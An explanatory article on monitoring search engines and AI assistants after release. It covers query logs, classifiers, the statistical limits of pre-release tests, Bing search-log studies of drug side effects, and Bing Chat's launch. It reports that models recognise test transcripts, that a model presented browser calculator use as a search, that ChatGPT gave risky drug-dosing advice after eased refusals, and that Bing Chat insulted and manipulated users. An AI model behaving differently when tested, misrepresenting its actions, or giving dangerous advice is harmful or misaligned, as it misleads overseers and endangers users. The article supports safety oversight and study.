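# Monitoring search and AI products for dangerous queries after release

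## What companies can see after release, and why testing beforehand is not enough

Companies that run search engines and AI assistants receive every question their users type and store many of them. Some of those questions concern weapons, poisons, risky combinations of medicines, or suicide. Post-release monitoring means watching a product in real use to find failures, misuse and changes over time. Pre-release testing is everything a company does to find failures before the public can use the product.

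Monitoring relies on the query log, a company's stored record of what users typed, when, and often from which account or device. A search engine's log usually also records which results users clicked. The log of an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT lets reviewers read both the user's requests and the assistant's answers. The company's retention rules and the user's settings determine how much of this data is kept and for how long.

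A search is often only a few words long and rarely includes the reason for it. A parent who has just found an open bottle, a nurse, a crime novelist and a person in danger may all search for how much of a painkiller is harmful. Other searches from the same device can help narrow down the reason, if the log links them. People talking to an assistant tend to explain themselves and rephrase after a refusal, and they sometimes describe a plan. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that one message to ChatGPT can look harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, looks worrying. Longer text is better evidence of intent, but it is far from proof. People write fiction, test what the product will do, and invent a profession to get past a refusal, and the company can seldom check any of this.

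### From traffic to action

No company can have its staff read everything, so monitoring runs as a chain in which each step passes less material to the next.

The company first chooses what to examine. To catch individual dangerous users, it has to screen as much traffic as it can by machine, but a random sample is enough to estimate how common something is. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of users, queries or conversations in which something occurs. The violation rate that Google published for its AI-written search summaries is one example. Samples can exclude whole categories of traffic, though. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after OpenAI had automatically removed identifying details. The analysis left out temporary chats,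 business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide have a reason to be in one of those groups, so the sample may miss them.

The next tool is the classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, such as "asks about weapons" or "does not". OpenAI also uses reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools produce flags, which mark a query, conversation or account for someone to look at further. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists reports from users and outsiders as a separate way to raise a flag.

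A classifier can flag a harmless case as dangerous (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Making it more sensitive reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and where dangerous users are very rare, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless people. False negatives are harder to count. OpenAI's account of how it fights child sexual abuse material says that its experts review a case only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. A company working this way learns how often its flags are wrong, but it cannot learn how many dangerous cases it misses unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged conversations.

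Trained staff at OpenAI then read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour, and dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, the company disables the account, closes the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Lesser measures include warnings, account restrictions and blocking certain search results. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, which can end in a law-enforcement referral, where the company itself decides to tell the police about a user. It makes a referral when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies this standard flexibly, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat.

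When the product is at fault, the process ends with the company fixing it instead, by training the model further, adding a filter, or removing a feature. OpenAI's description is useful for outlining the steps, but it is poor evidence of how well the process works because it gives no figures on how many conversations reach each step or how often reviewers misjudge them.

### Three kinds of finding

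Usage data can reveal a product failure, a user who may do harm, or a real-world hazard that users are encountering. The evidence and remedy differ for each.

A reviewer can recognize a product failure from the answer alone, without knowing who asked. Examples include an assistant giving a dangerous instruction or a search summary recommending something poisonous. The company needs to know how often the failure happens and fix the product. The early problems with Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's AI Overviews were of this kind.

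To find a user who may do harm, a company must know which account sent the messages, read them in order, and judge that person's intentions. It may need to do this even when the product refused every request. The company can then ban the user or refer them to the police, but a mistaken referral can send police to an innocent person's home. One example of this kind of case is the ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned months before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

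When a hazard exists in the world outside the product, both the product and the user may be blameless. In the standard example, researchers found signs of an interaction between two medicines in search logs, but only by combining the searches of many people. Fixing the search engine would not have helped, because doctors, patients and drug regulators were the ones who needed to know.

A single question to an assistant about taking two drugs together can raise all of these possibilities. A wrong answer is a product failure. A sudden rise in people describing the same symptoms may be a sign of a hazard that nobody has yet recognised. Occasionally, the person asking intends to drug someone else. A monitoring system that looks for only one of these will tend to classify the others as noise.

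### What testing before release misses

Pre-release testing relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and on red teaming, in which testers, by hand or with software, try to make a product do harm. In both, the testers choose the questions, so they miss any that don't occur to them and favour those likely to cause trouble.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared real traffic with a set of the company's own tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, extremist output in real use rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers. The rate then fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The tests found no extremist output from any of the four models, so they were no help in telling which way the rate was moving. The 18-fold figure deserves some caution because the starting rate,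 one answer in a million, rests on very few cases.

For harassment, the distortion ran the other way. GPT-5 failed on 24.1% of the test prompts, about 750 times the 0.032% rate in real answers. The test was meant to be hard, so this gap is not a defect, but it does mean that a test's failure rate does not measure how common failures are in real use.

Many tests are also easy to recognise. The team asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations, apparently because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one.

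Tests are also often short, while a troubled user may talk to an assistant for weeks. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its model's safety performance can degrade over longer interactions. Tests that use only single questions and answers cannot detect this decline.

OpenAI proposes making tests more realistic by using logs of real conversations. In a simulated deployment, the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and grades the result. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses were for extremism, where their results stayed at zero. The simulation still made large errors. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator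 hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Simulation also depends on monitoring an earlier release, because it needs that release's logs, and a company with a wholly new kind of product has none.

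### The rule of three

Even perfectly chosen tests would be too few to rule out rare failures. If n independent trials produce no failures and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this simple statistical formula to surgeons who report no complications.

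If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which n trials with no failures would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a company runs 10,000 tests of an assistant and sees no failures, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a product that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the company cannot tell from these tests. For example, if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the company would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests, yet the product would fail about 10,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the company would need to run three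 billion tests without a failure.

The ceiling is higher for any particular danger, because fewer of the tests cover it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. It applies to subjects of conversation in the same way. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests concern combinations of medicines, the ceiling for that subject is 3/200, or 1.5%.

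Medicine has long had this problem too. *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) points out that the harms and benefits of a new medicine are usually not fully known when regulators approve it. This is a large part of why regulators keep collecting reports afterwards.

Bigger samples help up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just rarer than that could still happen nearly 5,000 times daily. Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds in about 700,000 sampled items, for which the rule of three alone would give an upper limit of roughly 4 per million. But they assumed they would reliably find a new failure only if it appeared at least ten times,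 and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raised the upper limit to about 29 per million.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use, which they are not. Ten thousand rewordings of fifty questions give much less information than ten thousand separate questions. But if the questions are deliberately hard, a product that passes them may fail less often than 3/n on ordinary traffic. The tests put no upper limit on the rate of a danger that no tester thought of. Over time, users also find new uses for a product and share tricks that work.

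In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem of scale from the problem of unrepresentative questions, and offer a way to reduce the first. They note that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. An assistant can also answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer does not show that the next will be safe. They therefore estimate, for each test question, the probability p that a new answer shows the bad behaviour. Over n questions, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can come close to certainty even when every p is small.

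The questions with the highest probabilities carry most of the risk, and a larger set will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to forecast the risk in a larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation. However, an AI model wrote the questions for those misuse tests, and the method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, which a company can check only against real traffic.

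### What monitoring is for, according to NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report numbered AI 800-4 that draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. The report gives monitoring three purposes: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to identify unexpected consequences when people use AI in new or changing settings. It sorts the work into six categories and lists gaps and obstacles under each. The table gives one example from each category.

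| Category | Question | A gap or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable reference answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Poor understanding of what users intend |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI |
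| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident records that miss widely spread harm |

Dangerous queries have no category of their own. A request for help with a poison could count as misuse under security, a breach of the company's terms under compliance, or a question about intent under human factors. The gap on intent is the most serious for spotting dangerous users, because it remains even when the company has the whole conversation. Rao and colleagues also describe obstacles that affect every category. Monitoring can invade users' privacy, it requires money and skilled staff, and companies have few incentives to report incidents to one another. There are also no trusted common standards for what to measure or how.

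The report collects expert opinion, so it cannot show how widespread any of these gaps is. For instance, its entry on terms-of-service violations relies on a workshop participant's remark that many organisations do not monitor for abuse of models that others have modified, and on a paper about how little developers disclose about their enforcement. Neither source shows that the largest AI companies fail to monitor for violations.

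The lack of shared information affects outsiders most. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no validated method for monitoring AI after release. It warns that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use the product, and how harmful each use is. For example, it estimates that Americans seeking support with thoughts of self-harm had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations seeking such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from 60% to about a third.

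The example shows why a count needs a denominator, but its totals are unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market, and their model gives only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell. They also used failure rates that OpenAI had measured on conversations it described as challenging. Those rates probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

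## Bing search logs and the discovery of drug interactions

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete incident counts for decades. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it relies heavily on side-effect reports that doctors, patients and drug companies choose to send in. It collects these in a database called FAERS and looks for drugs and symptoms that appear together more often than chance would explain. Many patients who feel unwell never file a report, but some type their symptoms into a search engine.

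In the early 2010s, researchers at Microsoft and several universities tested whether search logs could reveal harmful drug interactions. In *Mining the Internet for Drug Information* (2014), Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, traced the project to a campfire conversation with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Russ Altman of Stanford University. Google Flu Trends, then a new service that estimated flu cases from searches, helped inspire them.

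### Paroxetine and pravastatin

In 2011, Nicholas Tatonetti and others reported that taking the antidepressant paroxetine together with pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol, can raise blood sugar. In *Web-scale pharmacovigilance*, White, Tatonetti and colleagues (2013) used search logs from 2010, so that news of the interaction could not have prompted anyone's searches.

The logs covered 12 months, about 6 million people, and 82 million queries about drugs, symptoms and medical conditions. The researchers identified people who had searched for paroxetine, pravastatin or both, and checked which had also searched for signs of high blood sugar. Slides that Horvitz presented in 2015, *Harnessing Web Search Data as Complementary Signals for Pharmacovigilance*, list nearly 80 terms for these signs. They include "high blood sugar" and "frequent urination", but also "tired", "hungry" and "confused".

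A broad list makes sense because somebody whose blood sugar is rising may notice only thirst or fatigue. But these complaints have many other causes. Tiredness, dry mouth and a low sex drive are all on the list, and paroxetine alone is known to cause them. Some people taking both drugs would search for these words even if the drugs did not interact, so the researchers needed to estimate how many.

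Their measure was the reporting ratio, which compares an observed frequency with an expected one:

RR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here a/b is the share of people who searched for both drugs who also searched for a sign of high blood sugar, and c/d is the share expected if the drugs do not interact. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 people who searched for both drugs also searched for a sign, compared with 40 of 1,000 in the comparison group, so the ratio is (80/1,000) / (40/1,000), or 2.

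Whether a ratio of 2 points to an interaction depends on the comparison group. Each drug may cause some symptoms by itself, and a person taking both then has two chances of getting them. Horvitz also gives a stricter ratio that allows for this:

R = observed rate / [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₀)]

The terms x₁ and x₂ are the risks that each drug adds alone, and x₀ is the background risk. In the invented example, suppose the background risk is 4%, paroxetine adds 2%, and pravastatin adds 1%. If the drugs act independently, the expected rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 6.9%. The observed 8% is now only 1.2 times the expected rate, so most of the apparent interaction disappears.

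In the real logs, people who had searched for both drugs were more likely to look up the symptoms. In *Internet searches reveal drug interactions?* (2013), Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, described this as the study's primary success. However, the searches for the two drugs in a pair fell within a day of each other in only about 30% of cases, and within a month in 61%. In the remaining cases, people looked up the drugs more than a month apart and may never have taken them together.

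A result from one drug pair could be due to chance, so the researchers also tested the method on 31 pairs known to raise blood sugar and 31 pairs that do not. The check was sensible but small. Even if the method had flagged none of the pairs that do not raise blood sugar, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three.

Lumley called the approach promising but pointed out that the researchers knew which drugs and symptoms to examine. A regulator looking for unknown interactions would not have that information. With 2,000 medicines there are about 2 million possible pairs, so a false-positive rate of 10% would produce roughly 200,000 false alarms for a single set of symptoms.

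A team at Yahoo was attempting this open-ended kind of search at about the same time. In *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs*, Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013) proposed a fully automated way to monitor single drugs and combinations, and reported previously unrecognised side effects. They argued that search data are most useful for detecting milder reactions that start late. Patients and doctors are more likely to report severe reactions that start suddenly, soon after the first dose, because the connection with the drug is easier to see.

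### Comparison with the FDA's reports

In 2014 the Microsoft group went from studying one drug interaction to studying serious side effects of individual drugs. It used 18 months of searches from 80 million people who had installed a Microsoft browser add-on and agreed to have their data collected. The add-on recorded searches on Google and Yahoo as well as Bing.

The new design compared each person with themselves. The researchers counted each person's searches for a condition or its symptoms during a 60-day period before their first search for a drug and a 60-day period after it. The query rate ratio is everyone's total "after" count divided by everyone's total "before" count. If three people made 4, 3 and 2 such searches afterwards and 1 each before, the ratio is (4 + 3 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 3. People who are older, sicker or more anxious than average do not distort this ratio much, because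 they were also older, sicker or more anxious in the earlier period.

People who look up a drug often go on to read about its side effects, so the researchers separated the two periods to exclude searches made out of that curiosity. They ignored every symptom search from a person's first search for the drug until seven days after the last, with an equal gap beforehand. To check whether this was enough, they looked at the pages that a sample of 1,000 searchers had visited during the gap. Only 1.4% of those who later searched for a symptom had already visited a page about it. The method also excluded explicit searches such as "piroxicam induced heart attack", and probably missed many reactions that came on within the first week.

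The test set contained 325 drug-condition pairs, of which 136 were true side effects and 189 were false ones. The conditions were heart attack, kidney failure, liver injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The researchers scored the method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

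Searches averaged 0.83 and the FDA's reports 0.81, a difference that was not statistically significant. Searches did best on digestive bleeding, at 0.92, and worst on heart attacks, at 0.73. Combining the two sources raised the average to 0.86. The researchers described this as a 19% improvement, meaning it removed about a fifth of the remaining error. The gain was modest but statistically significant, which suggests that searches contain some information that the official reports lack.

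However, all these side effects were already public knowledge. A person who has read that a drug can cause stomach bleeding may search for "stomach bleeding" without having any, and the method would count that search as a success. The researchers acknowledged that their scores might be too high for this reason.

### Finding side effects before they were public

In *Early identification of adverse drug reactions from search log data* (2016), White, Wang and colleagues examined whether Bing logs from 2011 to 2013 contained signs of drug side effects before the FDA added those side effects to drug labels in 2013.

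Side effects are often publicly known before they are added to a drug's label. The researchers therefore collected every page that Bing users had clicked on after searching for the drugs, and looked up old versions in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores periodic copies of websites. For about two thirds of the 62 label changes they started with, a page had already mentioned the drug and the side effect together, on average more than four years before the FDA changed the label. The researchers used only searches made before the first public mention or the label change, whichever came earlier, and dropped cases in which the first mention predated their logs. This left 15 of the 62, which they compared with 59 false pairs.

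This time they used data from 57 million people, each with at least 100 search sessions. They calculated the ratio of the number of people who searched for a drug and later for a side effect to the number expected to do so by chance. They ranked the pairs by the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to avoid being misled by pairs that few people had searched for.

The method reached an AUC of 0.82, but its accuracy depended on the time allowed between the two searches. When both terms appeared in the same query, the AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. It was 0.61 for searches within a day of each other, 0.72 within a week and 0.84 within two weeks. White and colleagues suggest that someone who searches for both at once is usually curious about a possible link, whereas someone who looks up a symptom weeks later is more likely to have it.

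They then discarded the most recent data to see how early the signal appeared.

| Months before the side effect became public | AUC, all pairs with data | AUC, the same 63 pairs throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.883 |
| 6 | 0.775 | 0.858 |
| 12 | 0.635 | 0.759 |
| 18 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| 24 | 0.637 | 0.637 |

The researchers concluded that they could forecast side effects accurately well in advance. The table supports this up to about six months ahead. At a year, the score for all pairs is much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The scores in the right-hand column are better, but they cover only pairs that people were already searching for two years ahead, and a regulator could not count on having such pairs. The apparent recovery at 24 months comes from a change in which pairs had data.

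The searches compared respectably with the FDA's own reports. Reports received up to the end of 2010 scored 0.80 and those received up to the end of 2011 scored 0.79, both slightly below the searches. When the researchers applied the same cutoff dates to the reports as to the searches, the reports scored 0.86. White and colleagues caution that no strictly fair comparison is possible, because the FDA uses these reports to decide which labels to change.

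### How many false alarms

A working system would need a threshold above which someone investigates. At a threshold that let through about 18 of 59 false pairs (30%), the 2016 study identified 13 of 15 true ones (86.7%), so more than half of the alarms were wrong. These figures use all the data up to the day the side effect became public. Six months earlier, the trade-off would have been worse. The 86.7% is also imprecise because it rests on only 15 true cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%.

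One pair in five in this test was a true side effect, but true ones would be far rarer in a search through all possible pairs. Suppose that 1 in 100 is real and that the system checks 10,000 pairs. It would catch 87 of the 100 real side effects and raise 2,970 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 35 would be right. Each alarm can require a costly investigation, and White and colleagues warn that too many alarms waste resources and lead staff to stop paying attention. They describe finding side effects among large numbers of possible pairs as an open question.

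*Validation of New Signal Detection Methods for Web Query Log Data* (2017) tested two other formulas on search logs. After filtering, they found 80% of the signals that standard methods detected in the FDA's reports, but they also produced many false positives. The study used the FDA's reports to decide which signals were correct, so some of the false positives may have been real side effects missing from those reports, and identifying them would require checking against medical evidence.

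Search logs are therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for generating one. If doctors have reported a few cases of an odd reaction to a new drug, a regulator could check whether people who search for the drug later search for symptoms of that reaction, and would have only one drug-reaction pair to test. Microsoft Research built a prototype for exploring such questions, the Behavioral Log-based Adverse Event Reporting System.

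### A search is not a diagnosis

The method assumes that people search for drugs they take and then for symptoms they have. Many searches don't fit this assumption, because people also look up a relative's medication or react to a frightening headline. Some people do have the symptom, but it comes from the illness the drug treats. Comparing each person's searches at different times does not fully solve this last problem, because a new prescription often arrives just when an illness changes.

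The researchers could filter out some of this. In the 2016 study, they removed users who made 1,000 or more searches in a day as probable bots, and users whose searches were more than 20% health-related as probable health professionals. The second filter is crude. A similar model in the 2014 study misclassified one in five people in a hand-labelled sample. The 2016 filter may also have removed very ill patients, who have good reason to search mostly about health.

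Linking searches to a person is unreliable too. Bing's identifiers came from browser cookies, so they changed whenever somebody cleared the cookies. On a shared computer, one person's search for a drug and another person's search for a symptom could look like evidence of a side effect.

The wording of a search offers better clues about whether the searcher is taking the drug. White and colleagues suggest looking for phrases such as "I was prescribed" or "first week on". They also found that including symptoms along with the names of the side effects made their predictions worse, probably because most symptoms have many possible causes.

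The terms under which Microsoft collected the 2014 data prohibited the researchers from asking searchers whether they had taken the drug and fallen ill. This rule protected people's privacy, which mattered because months of linked searches can identify someone even without a name. But it also meant that the researchers could not confirm any cases. To get around this, Horvitz proposed a clinical study in 2015 that would link online data to health records under an ethics board's supervision.

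### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which inspired the project, used the frequency of flu-related searches to estimate flu rates before official figures were available. Its estimates later ran too high, and it became the best-known example of how search data can mislead. In 2013 the journal *Nature* published an article headlined "When Google got flu wrong".

White and colleagues used that article and other published critiques to list factors that can change search frequencies when the underlying illness has not changed. These include media coverage, a pandemic such as the 2009 swine flu, and changes to the search engine itself. They took the last factor from "The parable of Google flu", a 2014 critique in *Science*.

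Suppose, for example, that 100,000 people have flu in a normal week and that flu-related searches total 200,000. A model trained on such weeks learns to divide searches by two. Then the television news reports a severe flu season, and worried but healthy people make another 200,000 searches. The model now estimates 200,000 cases, double the true number. The same error would occur if the company redesigned its search page in a way that led people to make more flu-related searches, and outsiders might not know about the change.

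Another source of information helps correct this problem, whereas more search data does not, because the extra searches are real and every additional user brings more of them. A company can correct its flu model with doctors' counts of cases, which arrive later. The drug researchers got their best results in 2014 by combining searches with the FDA's reports. White and colleagues also used archived web pages to see when a subject became public, and they suggest that this method could help other researchers discount the effect of news.

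A false alarm about a drug's rare side effect may go uncorrected for years, whereas an inflated flu estimate conflicts with the official count within weeks.

### Drug questions put to chatbots

People now put many of these questions to AI assistants. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that these questions are more than 5% of all messages. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, when a doctor or pharmacist may be hard to reach. These figures do not measure how many people ask about doses or combining drugs.

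Researchers do not appear to have published any work applying the search-log method to chatbot conversations in 2025 or 2026, but they have sorted health conversations by subject and purpose. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026 into 12 main kinds of request. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, people in nearly one in five conversations described their own symptoms, asked about their own test results or wanted help managing their own condition. Others asked on behalf of people who depend on them.

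Researchers built the test questions for *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) from recurring patterns in the use of Google's Gemini app. One template is for questions about whether it is safe to take a given medication with a given condition.

Chatbot logs would solve some of the problems with search logs. A user may write that she started a drug two weeks ago, takes another for blood pressure and has felt dizzy since Tuesday. Her message shows who was affected and in what order things happened, which the Bing researchers had to guess. But users often leave out important details. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found incomplete context and leading questions that can push a chatbot into agreeing with the user.

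The chatbot's own answers would create some of the links between drugs and symptoms in the log. If it lists dizziness as a possible side effect of a drug, some users will then ask about dizziness. An analyst would have to separate symptoms that users raised first from those the chatbot had already mentioned. A new version of the model could also change the pattern overnight, as a change to a search engine's rankings could.

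Research on social media gives some idea of what chatbot conversations could reveal. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a review article, describes an analysis by Somani and colleagues of more than 390,000 Reddit discussions about GLP-1 drugs, which include the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The analysis found known side effects and possible new ones, including menstrual changes. The review concludes that such data can suggest what to investigate but cannot show that a drug caused a symptom or how often it does so, because the posts rarely include a verified diagnosis or dose. Most chatbot conversations also lack this information.

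### The death of Sam Nelson

The best-documented case of harm after someone asked a chatbot about drugs is that of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from San Jose, California, who died on 31 May 2025. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (January 2026) draws on 18 months of his chat logs, which his mother provided. The toxicology report found a fatal combination of three substances that can slow breathing: alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects.

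In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would get him high, and it refused to answer. Later it answered such questions far more readily. In February 2025 he asked about taking a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him this was not safe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice on combining them. In another conversation it drew up a dosing plan for cough syrup based on how intoxicated he wanted to be.

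Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose of Xanax. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers became less cautious. Nelson asked whether kratom and Xanax together could blur his vision and said he did not want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT told him the effect was normal and would probably pass.

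He had been drinking on the night he died. He told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested a small dose if his symptoms were intense or he felt anxious. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom, and that AI does not ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

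Nelson's mother and stepfather sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. Their account differs from the logs that SFGATE described. The suit alleges that ChatGPT did not warn that the combination could be dangerous, according to Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a narrower complaint, that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination would likely kill him. Engadget also reports the claim that ChatGPT suggested Xanax unprompted, but SFGATE reported that Nelson brought it up himself.

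OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also pointed to the initial refusal. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. SFGATE reported that OpenAI had scored that version at 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones.

The logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but weaker evidence that its advice caused the death. Nelson was already using these drugs heavily, had been drinking despite the warning, and may have taken a stronger relative of kratom. ChatGPT still failed when it suggested a dose after identifying the danger, whatever a court decides about the cause of death.

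The methods that Microsoft tested on search logs would not have helped here, because toxicologists already knew that these substances are dangerous together. A system that read Nelson's conversations in sequence would have been much more likely to help, because it could have connected the reported overdose on 17 May with the question about the same drug two weeks later. The case became known because his mother found the conversation on his computer after his death.

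In a second lawsuit, from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her prescribed anti-seizure drug, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint states that she went from 400 milligrams a day to none before her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The article notes that no court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

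## The launches of Bing Chat and Google's AI Overviews

ChatGPT's warnings to Sam Nelson weakened over a ten-hour conversation. Microsoft had a related problem two years earlier. It tested a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, then added it to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to people on a waiting list. Within days, users found that long conversations could make the assistant behave strangely. Google also tested AI Overviews before it began showing them above search results to everyone in the United States in May 2024, but some of them gave absurd advice.

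### Bing Chat's first week

Microsoft started testing in late summer 2022. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company and OpenAI first red-teamed GPT-4 with no extra safeguards. Specialists then attacked Bing Chat itself in several rounds, and other testers without hostile aims looked for weak points.

After seven days of public use, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. People in more than 169 countries had tried the product, and 71% of ratings on its answers were thumbs up. The answers were weaker on fast-changing facts such as live sports scores. For questions about figures in financial reports, the company planned to give the model four times as much search material.

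The ratings covered individual answers, but the worst problem appeared only over many answers. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Some people were using the search tool for "social entertainment", which Microsoft admitted it had not fully foreseen.

Some of Bing Chat's replies had more serious problems than their tone. In a 2023 NPR report published by the Boston broadcaster GBH, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien said the chatbot had insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice, then told him again that it loved him.

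Microsoft's explanations were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Both are plausible given how Bing Chat worked. For every reply, the system sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a standing set of instructions. After twenty exchanges, the recent conversation could be long and include the model's own replies, so a hostile or affectionate reply became part of the input for the next one. Tests that start a new conversation for each question don't create these conditions.

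Microsoft soon limited Bing Chat users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation history after each session. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it justified the cap by reporting that the vast majority of people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

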